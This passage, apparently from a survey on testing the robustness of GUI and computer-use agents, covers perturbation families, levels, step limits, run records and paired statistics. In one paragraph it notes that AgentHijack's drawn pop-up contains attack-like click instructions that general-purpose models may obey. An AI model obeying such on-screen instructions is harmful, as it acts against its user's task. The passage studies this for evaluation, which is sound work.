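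A perturbation suite also needs a judge that is equally accurate with and without noise. The RealGUINoise judge's prompt names the noise type, which might make the judge too lenient or too harsh on the agent. Wu and colleagues could remove that line from the prompt and report the judge's errors separately for clean and noisy runs.

They could also try a different judge without running any agent again, because RealGUINoise stores the complete runs. *iPrefBench* (2026), a benchmark for personalised phone agents, rejudged all the runs in its main results with Gemini 3.7 Flash, which agreed with the original judge on 96.4% of the verdicts on task success.

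## Which families to include and how strong to make them

RealGUINoise has the longest list of changes, with 42 types, but it leaves out facts that change during a task. Together, the suites cover nine families. Three more suites add to parts of the list. *AndroidReality* (Liu, Da and colleagues, 2026) adds 24 kinds of perturbation to AndroidWorld, a benchmark of 116 phone tasks. *GUI-Perturbed* (Wang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026) alters archived web pages and tests whether models can still click the right element. *Are Android GUI Agents Robust Against Runtime Anomalies?* (2026) introduces AnTrap, which triggers anomalies on a phone while the agent is working.

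The ranges below are suggestions, based on the suites' own settings and on what ordinary software offers.

| Family | Entry point | Parameters | Suggested range | Solvability check | Suites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Display and resolution | Observation, or state if the display itself changes | Screenshot scale, display size, browser zoom | Scale 0.75 and 0.5; displays from 1280 × 720 to 2560 × 1440; zoom from 67% to 150% | A script hits a target near the far corner; a person can read the smallest text | AgentHijack, AndroidReality, GUI-Perturbed, OpenApps |
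| Overlays and subtitles | Observation, or state if the overlay is a real window | Size, position, wording | 2% to 10% of the screen | The overlay never hides a control the task needs | AgentHijack, RealGUINoise |
| Extra applications and distractor windows | State | Application, position, overlap, focus | 25% to 100% of the task window covered | A script brings the task window back and finishes | AgentHijack, OSWorld |
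| Appearance and content | State | Theme, font, language, number of records | Options the software offers; from 3 records to several hundred | Text stays legible and the data fit the task | OpenApps, DigiWorld, StressWeb, RealGUINoise, AndroidReality |
| Interruptions | Transition | Message, buttons, trigger, number | One to three per run, taking one click or several steps to clear | A script answers each window and finishes | D-GARA, StressWeb, RealGUINoise, AndroidReality, AnTrap |
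| Timing and network faults | Transition | Delay, type of fault, frequency | 1 to 10 seconds; errors on the first visit only | A script that waits or reloads finishes | WAREX, RealGUINoise, AndroidReality, AgentHijack |
| Changed control behaviour | Transition | Controls affected, notice | File lists separate from buttons and links; with and without a notice | The agent's own commands include the required action | StressWeb, RealGUINoise |
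| Injected errors | Transition, or state if the run starts after the error | Failure probability, step, error depth | Probability 0.1 to 0.35; 1 to 5 wrong steps | A script retries, or undoes the damage, and finishes | StressWeb, AgentHijack, AndroidReality, MobileBench-OL, GUI-RobustEval |
| Changed facts | State | Record, trigger, display of the new value | New value shown, linked or silent | A script that rereads the record finishes; the evaluator uses the current value | EnvOS, *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents*, OSWorld 2.0 |

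Facts can also change between tasks. In *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents*, an agent works through 16, 24 or 32 tasks in a row, and the first change comes between tasks 5 and 13, after the agent has had time to learn how things used to work. This variant only makes sense for agents that keep a memory from one task to the next.

### Where the results agree and clash

The results for visual changes seem to conflict across suites. Visual noise did the least damage of the four groups in RealGUINoise, and StressWeb's two perception settings were also fairly mild. In AgentHijack, however, pop-ups and half resolution were among the three worst disturbances for UI-TARS-1.5-7B, the best existing model tested. In AndroidReality, changes to the screen's appearance caused the largest drops in performance.

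Splitting AgentHijack's nine models into two groups removes much of the contradiction. The figures below, calculated from Sun and colleagues' results, show the percentage of each group's clean successes that a disturbance removed.

| | Six general-purpose models | Three UI-TARS models |
|---|---|---|
| Subtitle | 23 | 8 |
| Half resolution | 29 | 43 |
| Marks | 30 | 9 |
| Locked screen | 32 | 55 |
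| Blocked network | 34 | 12 |
| Window minimisation | 39 | 21 |
| Accidental click | 43 | 19 |
| Extra application | 47 | 17 |
| Pop-up | 69 | 38 |

The three mildest disturbances for the general-purpose models are all edits to the picture, which agrees with StressWeb and RealGUINoise, which tested the same kind of model. The six models had only about 136 successes in total without disturbances, so differences of a few points mean little. The damage from pop-ups, and from half resolution in the UI-TARS models, still needs explaining.

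The attack-like wording could account for some of the pop-up result. AgentHijack's drawn window contains instructions on where to click, which general-purpose models may be more inclined to obey. StressWeb's pop-ups are real windows that the agent can deal with, and they lowered the average score by only 20%. The age of the models can't explain this gap, because it also appears for Gemini-2.5-Pro, which was tested in both suites. Pop-ups reduced its successes by 36% in AgentHijack and its checkpoint score by 17% in StressWeb. But AgentHijack's pop-up also reappears in every screenshot, and its runs are much shorter. Testing drawn and real windows, each with and without an instruction to click, would help separate the causes.

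The drop at half resolution needs a different explanation. Editing the screenshot isn't harmful in itself, since marks and subtitles reduce the UI-TARS models' successes by less than a tenth. Half resolution changes the scale of everything on the screen, and a fault in converting coordinates would add to the loss.

StressWeb's agents can read the page's code, which may protect them when a page looks odd, but RealGUINoise is evidence against this as a general explanation. Its two screenshot-only agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, lost little performance under visual noise.

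AndroidReality's agents also worked from screenshots, but they used open UI-TARS and GUI-Owl models with 2 to 32 billion parameters. Liu and colleagues found that when a larger font or a rotated screen moved a button, these agents often clicked where it would normally have been, then repeated the click. Differences in the kind of model therefore fit the results better than differences in access to page code. Smaller models trained to operate interfaces seem to depend more on a familiar scale and layout. Age may also contribute, since GPT-5.5 is newer as well as more capable. Running a small model and a frontier model in the same suite, each with and without page code, would separate the effect of the model from that of page code.

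Part of the disagreement also comes from different definitions of "visual". RealGUINoise's visual group includes text shadows and tighter letter spacing, which hardly move anything on the screen, while AndroidReality's includes screen rotation and half-loaded pages. AndroidReality also applies only one perturbation to each task, so its families cover different tasks, and some of the differences between families may come from the tasks.

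Results agree more closely for actions that fail, which did the least damage in AndroidReality and moderate damage in StressWeb, since agents tend to repeat an action that had no visible effect. Interruptions had the most uneven results. In AndroidReality they lowered success by 2.3 percentage points for GUI-Owl-1.5-4B, 29.5 for GUI-Owl-1.5-2B and 26.1 for GUI-Owl-32B. Liu and colleagues attribute the smallest drop to the 4B model's low clean score of 43.1%, but that score still leaves room for a much larger drop.

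Because the weaknesses differ this much, a small suite should cover all three entry points before it adds a second version of any perturbation. A reasonable minimum is a display change, a distractor window, a real interruption, failed actions and a fact that changes silently. Marks and subtitles can wait, because they did little harm to the stronger agents.

### GUI-Perturbed: testing one click at a time

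Wang and colleagues tested grounding on its own. They started from Mind2Web, a collection of recorded web sessions with saved copies of the pages, and chose 390 steps with one correct target each. They then produced four versions of every page:

| Version | Change |
|---|---|
| Original | None |
| Style | New visual style, with buttons in a different order |
| Zoom | Page at 70% of its normal size |
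| Small text | Fonts at 80% of their size, with a minimum of 11 pixels |

Each step also has a direct instruction, which names the target (the "Submit" button), and a relational instruction, which describes the target by its position (the button above "Email"). That gives 3,120 test items. Human reviewers kept a step only if its target was correct and unambiguous in all four versions.

The three models are from 2025 and have 7 billion parameters each. UI-TARS-1.5-7B builds on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and GTA1-7B is UI-TARS-1.5-7B with further reinforcement learning. Each figure is the percentage of clicks that hit the target, averaged over runs with and without written reasoning.

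| | Direct, original | Direct, zoom | Relational, original | Relational, zoom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTA1-7B | 92.8 | 89.2 | 65.8 | 57.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86.9 | 83.6 | 45.0 | 40.1 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 91.0 | 84.9 | 35.0 | 29.6 |

Relational instructions lowered scores by 27 to 56 points, far more than the zoom did. UI-TARS-1.5-7B was better than Qwen2.5-VL-7B at finding a named button but worse at finding one by its position. These results show how much a test can miss when every instruction names the target, although changing the instruction isn't a perturbation in the sense used here.

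A change can also alter many clicks while barely changing the average hit rate. Over 4,680 comparisons, the new style turned 378 hits into misses and 320 misses into hits, which changed 15% of outcomes but lowered the hit rate by only 1.2 points. The zoom changed a similar number of outcomes, 726, but 485 of them were hits that became misses, so the hit rate fell by 5.2 points. Small text lowered the hit rate by 0.7 points. It is a very weak change because, with the 11-pixel minimum, 12-pixel text shrinks by only 8% and 10-pixel text grows.

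Wang and colleagues saw models click where the target had been at normal size, and they conclude that models memorise where elements sit at a fixed scale. Smaller targets could explain at least some of the misses more simply. At 70% zoom, a button of 100 × 30 pixels shrinks to 70 × 21, so a click 12 pixels above its centre hits the original but misses the smaller one. Testing at 130% zoom would help distinguish the two explanations, because it also moves the targets but makes them larger.

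Fine-tuning UI-TARS-1.5-7B on altered pages didn't help, and increasing the number of examples from 6,500 to about 25,000 made the results worse. The fine-tuning adjusted only 0.042% of the model's parameters, so more thorough training might still work.

### What single clicks predict about whole tasks

Small losses in accuracy per click can add up over a task. If a task needs ten correct clicks and the agent can't recover from a miss, an accuracy of 91.0% gives a success rate of 0.910¹⁰, or 39%. Under zoom, accuracy is 84.9%, which gives a success rate of 19%. The six-point drop per click would halve the agent's success rate, about the same reduction that AgentHijack found for the same model at half resolution.

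If the agent can retry each click once, and the retry is independent of the first attempt, the two rates become 92% and 79%. But a model that misjudges a position once will often misjudge it again on the same screen, as the repeated clicks in AndroidReality suggest. A miss can also open a menu or delete something, so the real effect depends on how the agent recovers, which a single-click test doesn't measure.

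Grounding scores are a poor guide to task success for other reasons too. On ScreenSpot-v2, a standard grounding test, GTA1-7B scored 92.4% and UI-TARS-1.5-7B scored 89.7%. The gap was much wider on OSWorld, where GTA1-7B scored 45.2% with OpenAI's o3 as its planner and UI-TARS-1.5-7B scored 27.4%.

Single-click tests are still useful for choosing how strong to make a perturbation. They need no virtual machine, so a designer can try ten zoom settings on 390 targets with 3,900 model calls per agent, then run whole tasks at the few settings where accuracy changes most. They can't help set levels for interruptions, delays or changed facts, which only arise over several steps.

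### Choosing the levels

StressWeb, by Bai and colleagues, tests each change at a single level. With only one level, two agents can look equally robust at half scale even though one already struggles at 0.75 and the other would collapse at 0.25. Three levels besides the clean run are usually enough: one that users meet every day, one they meet on a bad day, and one beyond normal use to find where the agent breaks. An average meant to describe everyday performance should leave out the third level.

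Real use should determine the first two levels. For displays, the designer can take common sizes such as 1920 × 1080, 1366 × 768 and 1280 × 720. For zoom, the designer can use the browser's fixed steps, which in Chrome include 67% and 75% but not 70%. For delays, the designer can log how long the target software takes to respond and use the median and the 95th percentile. If those are 0.8 and 6 seconds, the third level could be 15 seconds. The designer should choose the levels before testing any agent, since picking those that cause large drops in performance would decide the result in advance.

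Changes from different families can be roughly compared by how much extra effort they require from people. In StressWeb, students needed no extra steps for visual distortion, hardly any for the double-click rule and about three for pop-ups or failed actions. By that measure, the double-click rule was a mild change, yet it hurt agents severely, and much more than failed actions did. Step counts don't include the effort of reading a distorted page, so it makes sense to time people as well.

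### Leaving room to recover

A stronger perturbation needs a more generous step limit. Suppose a task takes m actions, each action fails with probability p, and the agent repeats every failed action. The probability that it finishes within L steps is

P = Σ C(L, j) (1 − p)ʲ pᴸ⁻ʲ, summed over j from m to L.

For a task of ten actions, a perfect agent needs a limit of 14 steps to finish at least 99% of the time when p is 0.1. It needs 18 when p is 0.2, and 24 when p is 0.35, the value StressWeb uses.

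These step counts are minimums, because agents also spend steps noticing that something went wrong. A better starting point is the number of steps the agent takes in its successful clean runs, plus an allowance for recovery at the highest perturbation level. The clean and perturbed runs must have the same limit, because extra steps in the perturbed runs could hide some of the drop in success. To check the limit, the designer can rerun a sample of tasks with twice as many steps. If success rises noticeably, the original limit was too low.

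AndroidReality also reports step overhead, the average number of steps with a perturbation minus the average without it. Agents that give up early, as they did in WAREX, make this number smaller. Counting only tasks the agent solved both with and without the perturbation avoids this problem.

### A distractor window, specified in full

Sun and colleagues tested AgentHijack's extra application in only one form. A fuller specification could look like this:

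| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Application | Text editor, file manager, image viewer or PDF reader, but never one the task uses |
| Content | An ordinary document or folder with no request to the agent |
| Overlap | Share of the task window that the distractor covers |
| Position | Random, but entirely within the task window |
| Focus | The distractor has keyboard focus at levels 1 to 3 |
| Trigger | Once, after the task's set-up and before the first screenshot |
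| Seed | The task's number, for every agent and level |
| Level 0 | The application runs but is minimised, and the task window has focus |
| Level 1 | 25% overlap |
| Level 2 | 50% overlap |
| Level 3 | 100% overlap |

Suppose the task window fills a 1920 × 1080 screen. At level 1, the distractor covers a quarter of the task window's area and measures 960 × 540. At level 2, it covers half, so each side is √0.5 times the full length, which gives 1358 × 764. At level 3, it fills the screen. The seed picks the application and two numbers between 0 and 1, say 0.75 and 0.2. The program multiplies these by the free horizontal and vertical space to place the distractor's top-left corner, which is at (0.75 × 960, 0.2 × 540) = (720, 108) at level 1 and (422, 63) at level 2. The application and relative position stay the same across levels, so only the size changes.

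Level 0 is a control for the side effects of launching an application, which can slow the machine or add an icon to the taskbar. A covered window would not be the cause of a drop in performance at this level. Kadu and colleagues use a similar control in EnvOS when they change a record that is irrelevant to the task.

Focus determines where typed text goes, so an agent that types a formula without first clicking on its spreadsheet will type it into the text editor. To measure this effect separately, the designer can repeat level 2 with the task window focused and the distractor pinned on top.

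At levels 1 and 2, one click on the visible part of the task window brings it forward. At level 3, the agent can press Alt+Tab or use the taskbar, which is also a single step. The levels therefore differ in how much the agent can see, but recovery takes the same amount of work.

For the solvability check, a script brings the task window back and completes the task at every level, using only the commands available to the agent. It should also handle the dialog about saving changes that opens if the agent types into the text editor and then closes it. The evaluator must give the same verdict whether the distractor is open or closed at the end. Since window managers sometimes move new windows or don't give them focus, the test program should record the actual overlap and focus at the first screenshot, and whether the distractor hides the first control the task needs.

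### Covering combinations in few runs

Real computers can have a small screen, a slow network and a window in the way all at once. Bai and colleagues applied StressWeb's perturbations mostly one at a time and left combinations to future work. Testing every combination is rarely practical, because the nine families give 512 combinations even if each is only on or off.

Software testers often settle for covering every pair of settings. Four families with three levels each have 81 combinations, but nine runs of each task are enough to cover all the pairs:

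| Run | Display | Distractor overlap | Failed actions | Page delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1920 × 1080 | None | None | None |
| 2 | 1920 × 1080 | 25% | 10% | 5 s |
| 3 | 1920 × 1080 | 100% | 20% | 2 s |
| 4 | 1366 × 768 | None | 10% | 2 s |
| 5 | 1366 × 768 | 25% | 20% | None |
| 6 | 1366 × 768 | 100% | None | 5 s |
| 7 | 1280 × 720 | None | 20% | 5 s |
| 8 | 1280 × 720 | 25% | None | 2 s |
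| 9 | 1280 × 720 | 100% | 10% | None |

Any two settings from different columns occur together in exactly one run. For example, only run 9 combines the smallest display with a fully covered task window. Run 1 is the clean run.

The table helps the designer find problems but not explain them, because a bad result in run 6 could come from the display, the distractor, the delay or some combination of them. The designer also needs results for each family alone. Suppose an agent keeps 90% of its successes with the smaller display, 80% with the distractor covering the window and 95% with the delay. If the three don't affect each other, it should keep about 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.95, or 68%, in run 6. If it keeps only 40%, the next step is to test each pair of families separately.

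Whether two changes make each other worse can depend on whether one measures the loss as a share of hits or in percentage points. In GUI-Perturbed, the zoom removed 4% to 7% of the hits with direct instructions and 11% to 15% with relational ones, so the combination looks especially harmful by the first measure. But UI-TARS-1.5-7B lost slightly fewer percentage points with relational instructions (5.4) than with direct ones (6.2).

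Some combinations create a problem that neither family causes alone. In run 7, one action in five fails and pages take five seconds to respond, so at first the agent can't tell a failed click from a slow page. If it clicks again too soon, it may carry out the action twice. The step limit has to allow for waiting, and the evaluator has to check for duplicate actions.

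## Repeating runs and separating a change's effect from chance

An agent can score lower on a perturbed run than on a clean one even if the perturbation has no effect. A website may have changed between the runs, the machine may have been slower, or the model may have happened to choose a different first click. A designer can prevent some of these differences by keeping the environment constant and trace others by keeping good records. The remaining differences are due to chance, and repeated runs are needed to measure how large they are.

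### How a fixed benchmark drifts

OSWorld's tasks have changed since the original release, even though the benchmark restores its virtual machine from a snapshot before each task. In July 2025 its maintainers released OSWorld-Verified, a revision that fixed more than 300 reported problems. According to XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025), the work took about ten people two months, although the team had spent over 400 hours checking the tasks before the original release.

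Some of the causes lay outside the machine. Speedtest.net removed a CSV export that one task relied on, and the car-rental site Budget.com began to show captchas. Google Drive, which hosted the tasks' files, temporarily blocked all downloads whenever there were too many, so the team moved the files to Hugging Face.

Other problems depended on the machine's speed. In one task, the user wants a screenshot copied to the cursor's position, and the set-up puts the cursor on the ninth line by pressing the down key eight times. If LibreOffice Writer is still loading, the key presses don't move the cursor as intended, and the agent starts from the wrong state. On Amazon's cloud, LibreOffice at first took a minute to open. The team cut the machine image from 50 GB to 25 GB and made the set-up wait until each file was open.

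Perturbation suites are especially prone to this fault because an extra application or a slow network can delay the set-up. The perturbation should therefore start only after the set-up has finished and the test program has confirmed the starting state.

Repairs also change what a score means. XLANG Lab mainly changed evaluators and left the instructions alone where it could, to keep scores comparable. But Epoch AI found that the update affected most instructions, and that the maintainers have since changed about another 10%. A clean score from one release therefore can't serve as a baseline for perturbed runs on another. The designer has to run the clean and perturbed conditions on the same release and, where a task uses live websites, at about the same time.

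XLANG Lab now flags volatile tasks with a field called "possibility_of_env_change", which makes it easy to report them separately. *OSWorld 2.0* avoids much of the problem by hosting its own versions of 31 websites, which keep a fixed layout and don't block automated visitors. A designer can check how repeatable an environment is by replaying recorded clicks several times without a model, as D'Oro and colleagues did with their replay script. Any difference between the replays comes from the environment.

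### What to record for each run

| Part of the run | What to fix or record |
|---|---|
| Machine | Snapshot, processor and memory, screen size, clock and time zone |
| Software | Version of each application, installed fonts, automatic updates switched off |
| Websites and files | Local copies with a version number; a list of any live sites still in use |
| Task | Benchmark release, instruction, evaluator, step limit |
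| Perturbation | Family, level, all parameters, seed |
| Trigger log | Whether the perturbation occurred, at which step and time, and exactly what it changed |
| Screenshots | One just before and one just after the perturbation, plus the image the model received |
| Agent | Exact model version, prompt, sampling settings, number of past screenshots, version of the controlling software |
| Other models | Version of any judge or simulated user |
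| Order | Start time and place in the sequence of runs |

*LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), which introduces a system for running agents on long tasks, records much of this for its tests on OSWorld 2.0. It lists the benchmark release by date, the machine image, the mocked websites, the screen size and the exact version of the tools inside the machine. It also names the model behind the evaluator and the simulated user. An update to either could change the scores even if the agent stayed the same.

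The perturbation's random choices need their own seed, separate from the model's sampling. Sun and colleagues list no seed among AgentHijack's settings, although the program picks random positions for the marks and a random button for the accidental click. The published algorithm places the marks, fifty stars, in new positions on every screenshot. Two agents therefore face different stars, and nobody can recreate the exact screenshot in which one of them missed its target.

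Storing one seed per run doesn't fully solve this. If the program takes its random numbers from a single stream, an agent that needs an extra step shifts all the later numbers. Computing a new seed at each step from the task, run and step numbers is safer. For example, every agent then gets the same stars at step 5 of its second run of task 40. Each repetition also gets a new placement, so the average doesn't depend on one lucky position.

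Even this isn't enough for the accidental click, because the program chooses from the buttons on the screen at that moment. If one agent has 30 buttons on its screen at step 3 and another has 12, the same random number selects different buttons. The trigger log must therefore name the button. The log also identifies runs in which the perturbation never happened, a problem that Kadu and colleagues met while developing EnvOS. A person can check the log against the two screenshots.

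### Chance at temperature zero

Setting the model's temperature to 0 can reduce chance variation between runs. A language model normally draws each piece of text at random from the likely candidates, and the temperature setting controls how often it picks less likely ones. At temperature 0, it always picks the most likely candidate.

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues tried this on OSWorld with three open models. They also used batch-invariant inference, which keeps a model's output from depending on how many other requests the server is handling. Each model attempted every task three times. The figures are percentages.

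| | Average success, normal | Average success, deterministic | Solved all three times, normal | Solved all three times, deterministic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 32.9 | 29.3 | 22.2 | 16.6 |
| OpenCUA | 22.6 | 25.9 | 12.5 | 18.0 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 25.3 | 29.0 | 15.2 | 20.5 |

Deterministic output made Qwen3-VL-8B less reliable and the other two models more reliable, but repeated runs still differed. If they had been identical, the two deterministic columns would match, because every task would have ended the same way all three times. The gaps between the columns imply that at least 12% of tasks still had mixed results with each model. Presumably most of this variation came from the machine and the web, for example when a page loaded too late for the screenshot. The gaps also remained when the model had to write a plan once and follow it in every run.

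Some models can't be run at temperature 0. GPT-5's interface, for example, requires a temperature of 1. Using temperature 0 also limits the test to one of the routes the agent might take. A tiny change in the image can switch the model to another route, which may turn a failure into a success as easily as a success into a failure.

Coding agents' scores also vary between runs. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. Scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points from one pass through the benchmark to another, and their standard deviation was over 1.5 points even at temperature 0.

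### New wallpaper and a moved dock

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues also measured how much seemingly trivial differences between desktops matter. They altered OSWorld's Ubuntu desktop in two ways:

| | Default | First altered desktop | Second altered desktop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wallpaper | Jammy Jellyfish | Jammy Jellyfish | Optical Fibers |
| Cursor size | 24 pixels | 48 pixels | 16 pixels |
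| Dock with application icons | Left | Bottom | Right |
| Icon theme | Yaru | Adwaita | Humanity |
| Time zone | Los Angeles | Tokyo | London |

Each agent attempted every task three times on the default desktop for the baseline. The comparison used the first of those runs plus one run on each of the two altered desktops, so its Pass^3 is the share of tasks that the agent solved on all three desktops. Success rates are in percent.

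| | Average success, same desktop | Average success, three desktops | pass^3, same desktop | pass^3, three desktops | Net change in tasks solved every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2 | 67.5 | 61.2 | 55.7 | −20 |
| GPT-5 | 57.6 | 56.1 | 45.4 | 41.6 | −10 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 50.8 | 51.6 | 35.7 | 35.5 | −1 |

Claude solved about 221 of the 361 tasks in every run on the default desktop, but only about 201 on all three desktops, a statistically significant drop. Comparing the average success rates of the two conditions understates the effect because both include the same default-desktop run. Without that run, Claude's success rate was about 4 percentage points lower on the altered desktops than in the other two default runs.

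GPT-5's drop was not significant, but its reported figures are slightly inconsistent. A fall from 45.4% to 41.6% is about 14 tasks, while the reported net change is 10. A net loss of 10 would be significant only if at most 26 tasks had changed status in either direction, and a net loss of 14 only if at most 50 had. The paper doesn't report how many did. Kimi's score hardly changed, which Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues attribute to its already low pass^3. But Kimi solved about 129 tasks every time, so its score could still have fallen substantially.

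The evidence for harm thus comes from one model. With three models and a 5% threshold, the probability that at least one would cross it by chance is about 14%. The test would be worth repeating with newer models, since *OSWorld 2.0* reports a score of 83.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 on OSWorld-Verified.

The changes may not all be cosmetic, either. Tokyo is 16 or 17 hours ahead of Los Angeles, so the altered machine has a different date for about two thirds of the day. This could change the right answer to a task about "tomorrow" or "next weekend", and an evaluator that runs in another time zone might reject a correct booking. Moving the dock shifts every icon on it and changes the space left for windows. Because all the properties changed together (except the wallpaper in the first altered desktop), the results can't show which mattered. Keeping the time zone fixed would remove the most doubtful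 change.

A harmless change of this kind is a useful control in a perturbation suite. If a new wallpaper and icon theme lower an agent's score by 4 points, a subtitle that also lowers it by 4 points does no more harm than ordinary differences between desktops.

### Comparing results task by task

To judge whether such drops could be chance, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues used two paired tests, which compare each task with itself. Pairing helps because tasks differ enormously in difficulty, and that difference cancels out when the same task appears in both conditions. Take ten invented tasks, each with three clean and three perturbed runs:

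| Task | Clean successes | Perturbed successes | Change | Rank of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 | – |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | −1 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | −2 | 6 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | −3 | 8 |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | +1 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 2 | 1 | −1 | 2.5 |
| 7 | 2 | 0 | −2 | 6 |
| 8 | 2 | 0 | −2 | 6 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |

McNemar's test, as the team applied it, considers only whether the agent solves a task every time. Let b be the number of tasks that gain this status under the perturbation and c the number that lose it. Here b is 1 (task 5) and c is 3 (tasks 2, 3 and 4). The test statistic is

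χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c) = 4 / 4 = 1.

The test statistic would have to exceed 3.84 to be significant at the 5% level. With so few tasks, an exact calculation is better. If each of the four tasks were equally likely to go either way, a split at least as uneven as three to one would occur 63% of the time.

The Wilcoxon signed-rank test also uses the size of each change. It leaves out tasks 1 and 10, which didn't change, and ranks the other eight from the smallest change to the largest. Tied tasks get the average of the ranks they occupy, so the four tasks that changed by one success, which occupy ranks 1 to 4, each get 2.5. The ranks of the improvements add up to 2.5 and those of the declines to 33.5. If improvements and declines were equally likely, a result at least this lopsided would occur 3.9% of the time.

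The tests disagree because of tasks 6 to 9. The agent did worse on all four, but it hadn't solved any of them on every run before the change, so McNemar's test doesn't count them. McNemar's test suits a designer who wants to know whether users can still rely on the agent, while the Wilcoxon test detects partial losses. The designer should choose the main test before seeing the results.

A suite with many perturbations also needs a correction for the number of tests. AgentHijack compares nine models under nine disturbances, which makes 81 comparisons with clean runs. At the 5% level, about four would be significant even if no disturbance had any effect. Holm's procedure, which is available in the Python library introduced in *evalci* (2026), sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/81, the next with 0.05/80 and so on, stopping at the first that exceeds its threshold.

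### How many runs a small drop needs

In AgentHijack, a subtitle lowered UI-TARS-1.5-7B's success rate from 24.21% to 22.75%. That is a drop of 1.46 points, or about five of the 369 tasks. Sun and colleagues give no margin of error, so assume that each task ran once in each condition. If the two scores came from unrelated sets of tasks, the 95% margin of error for the difference would be

1.96 × √(0.2421 × 0.7579/369 + 0.2275 × 0.7725/369) = 0.061,

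or 6.1 points. The true effect could be anything from a loss of 7.6 points to a gain of 4.7.

Pairing the tasks gives a narrower margin. If b of the n tasks go from failure to success and c from success to failure, it is

1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n.

The published scores give only the difference between b and c, which is about five. Normal runs of the same model by Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues help to estimate the sum of b and c. Those runs had an average success rate of 25.3% and a pass^3 of 15.2%, which imply that 10% to 20% of tasks, or 37 to 75 of the 369, change result from one run to the next on an unaltered desktop.

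The two teams used different settings, so this is only a rough guide. If we take 55 as a middle value, the subtitle result might consist of 30 losses and 25 gains, which makes the margin 3.9 points. If the subtitle had no effect and 55 tasks changed outcome at random, a net difference of at least five tasks in either direction would still appear about 59% of the time.

Repeating every task narrows the margin further:

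| Runs of each task in each condition | Margin without pairing | Margin with pairing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.1 points | 3.9 points |
| 3 | 5.2 points | 2.3 points |
| 8 | 4.9 points | 1.4 points |
| 15 | 4.8 points | 1.0 point |

Without pairing, repetition soon stops helping because it can't remove the differences in difficulty between tasks. The paired column assumes that the subtitle affects all tasks about equally. If it severely affected a few tasks and had no effect on the rest, the paired margin would shrink more slowly.

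Eight runs are just enough for a measured drop of 1.46 points to stand out from zero. But if the true drop is 1.46 points, the measured one will fall short of that about half the time. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), a study of coding agents, uses a rule that gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference:

runs per condition ≈ 16 × (standard deviation between runs)² / (difference)².

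In this example, the standard deviation of the overall score between runs is about 1.4 points, close to what Bjarnason and colleagues found for coding agents. Detecting the subtitle's effect would take about 15 runs of each task per condition, or some 11,000 runs in total. Detecting a drop of 5 points would take only two runs of each task per condition. So many runs make little sense for a subtitle, so a designer should decide in advance what size of drop matters and plan the number of runs needed to detect it.

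The same estimate can be applied roughly to AgentHijack's other results. With one run per condition and 55 tasks changing outcome, a net loss of at least 15 tasks would be significant. For UI-TARS-1.5-7B, pop-ups, half resolution and the locked screen cause losses far above this threshold, and the extra application is narrowly above it, at about 18 tasks. Window minimisation, at about 12 tasks, falls below the threshold, as do marks, the subtitle, the accidental click and the blocked network.

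Even a significant result from two single runs can mislead. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a small p-value describes the two runs but can't establish that the methods behind them differ. This problem is most serious when something affects a whole run at once. If all the clean runs are on Monday and all the perturbed runs are on Tuesday, a slow server on Tuesday can lower many scores together, which violates the assumption in McNemar's test that tasks are independent. Interleaving clean and perturbed runs in random order over several days guards against this.

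### Intervals for three runs

Results for a single task or configuration rest on very few runs. The usual 95% interval for a success rate p̂ from R runs, which statisticians call the Wald interval, is

p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/R).

If an agent fails all three runs, the estimated success rate p̂ and its margin of error are both 0. The interval then implies that the agent will certainly never succeed, which three runs can't establish.

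D'Oro and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval instead. It contains every true success rate p that would make the observed result unsurprising, meaning that p̂ lies within 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/R) of p. The margin depends on the rate under consideration instead of the observed one, so it doesn't vanish after three failures. Solving for p, with z = 1.96, gives

centre = (p̂ + z²/2R) / (1 + z²/R)

margin = z / (1 + z²/R) × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/R + z²/4R²).

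For three runs, the two methods give:

| Successes | Usual interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 56% |
| 1 | −20% to 87% | 6% to 79% |
| 2 | 13% to 120% | 21% to 94% |
| 3 | 100% to 100% | 44% to 100% |

The Wilson intervals are very wide, as they should be, because an agent that fails all three runs may still have a true success rate of 50%. After twenty failures in twenty runs, the interval narrows to between 0% and 16%.

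D'Oro and colleagues tested the usual interval and the Wilson interval in a simulation based on their DigiWorld results. In nearly all configurations, the agent had either failed every time (about 68%) or succeeded every time (about 32%). For each configuration, they drew a plausible true success rate given the result. After three failures, for example, these rates averaged 12.5%. They then simulated new runs at the drawn rate and checked whether each interval contained it. With three runs, the usual interval contained the true rate only 25% of the time, while the Wilson interval stayed close to the intended 95%.

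The 25% coverage figure depends heavily on how the team drew the true success rates, because their method never gives exactly 0% or 100%. In nearly three quarters of the simulated sets of three runs, all three runs have the same result, so the usual interval has zero width and must miss the true rate. But if an agent truly can't do a task, an interval of 0% to 0% is correct, so the real coverage could be well above 25%. The Wilson interval is still the better choice, because three runs can't distinguish an impossible task from one the agent solves 12% of the time.

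### Resampling every level of the suite

The margin of error for a whole suite's score has to account for the fact that repeated runs of the same task tend to agree. In the example above, 369 tasks with three runs each give 1,107 results. Treating these as independent gives a margin of 2.5 points for a success rate of 24.21%, while allowing for the agreement between runs gives about 3.7 points. The smaller margin would hold only for these particular tasks, and a designer usually wants to draw conclusions about similar tasks as well.

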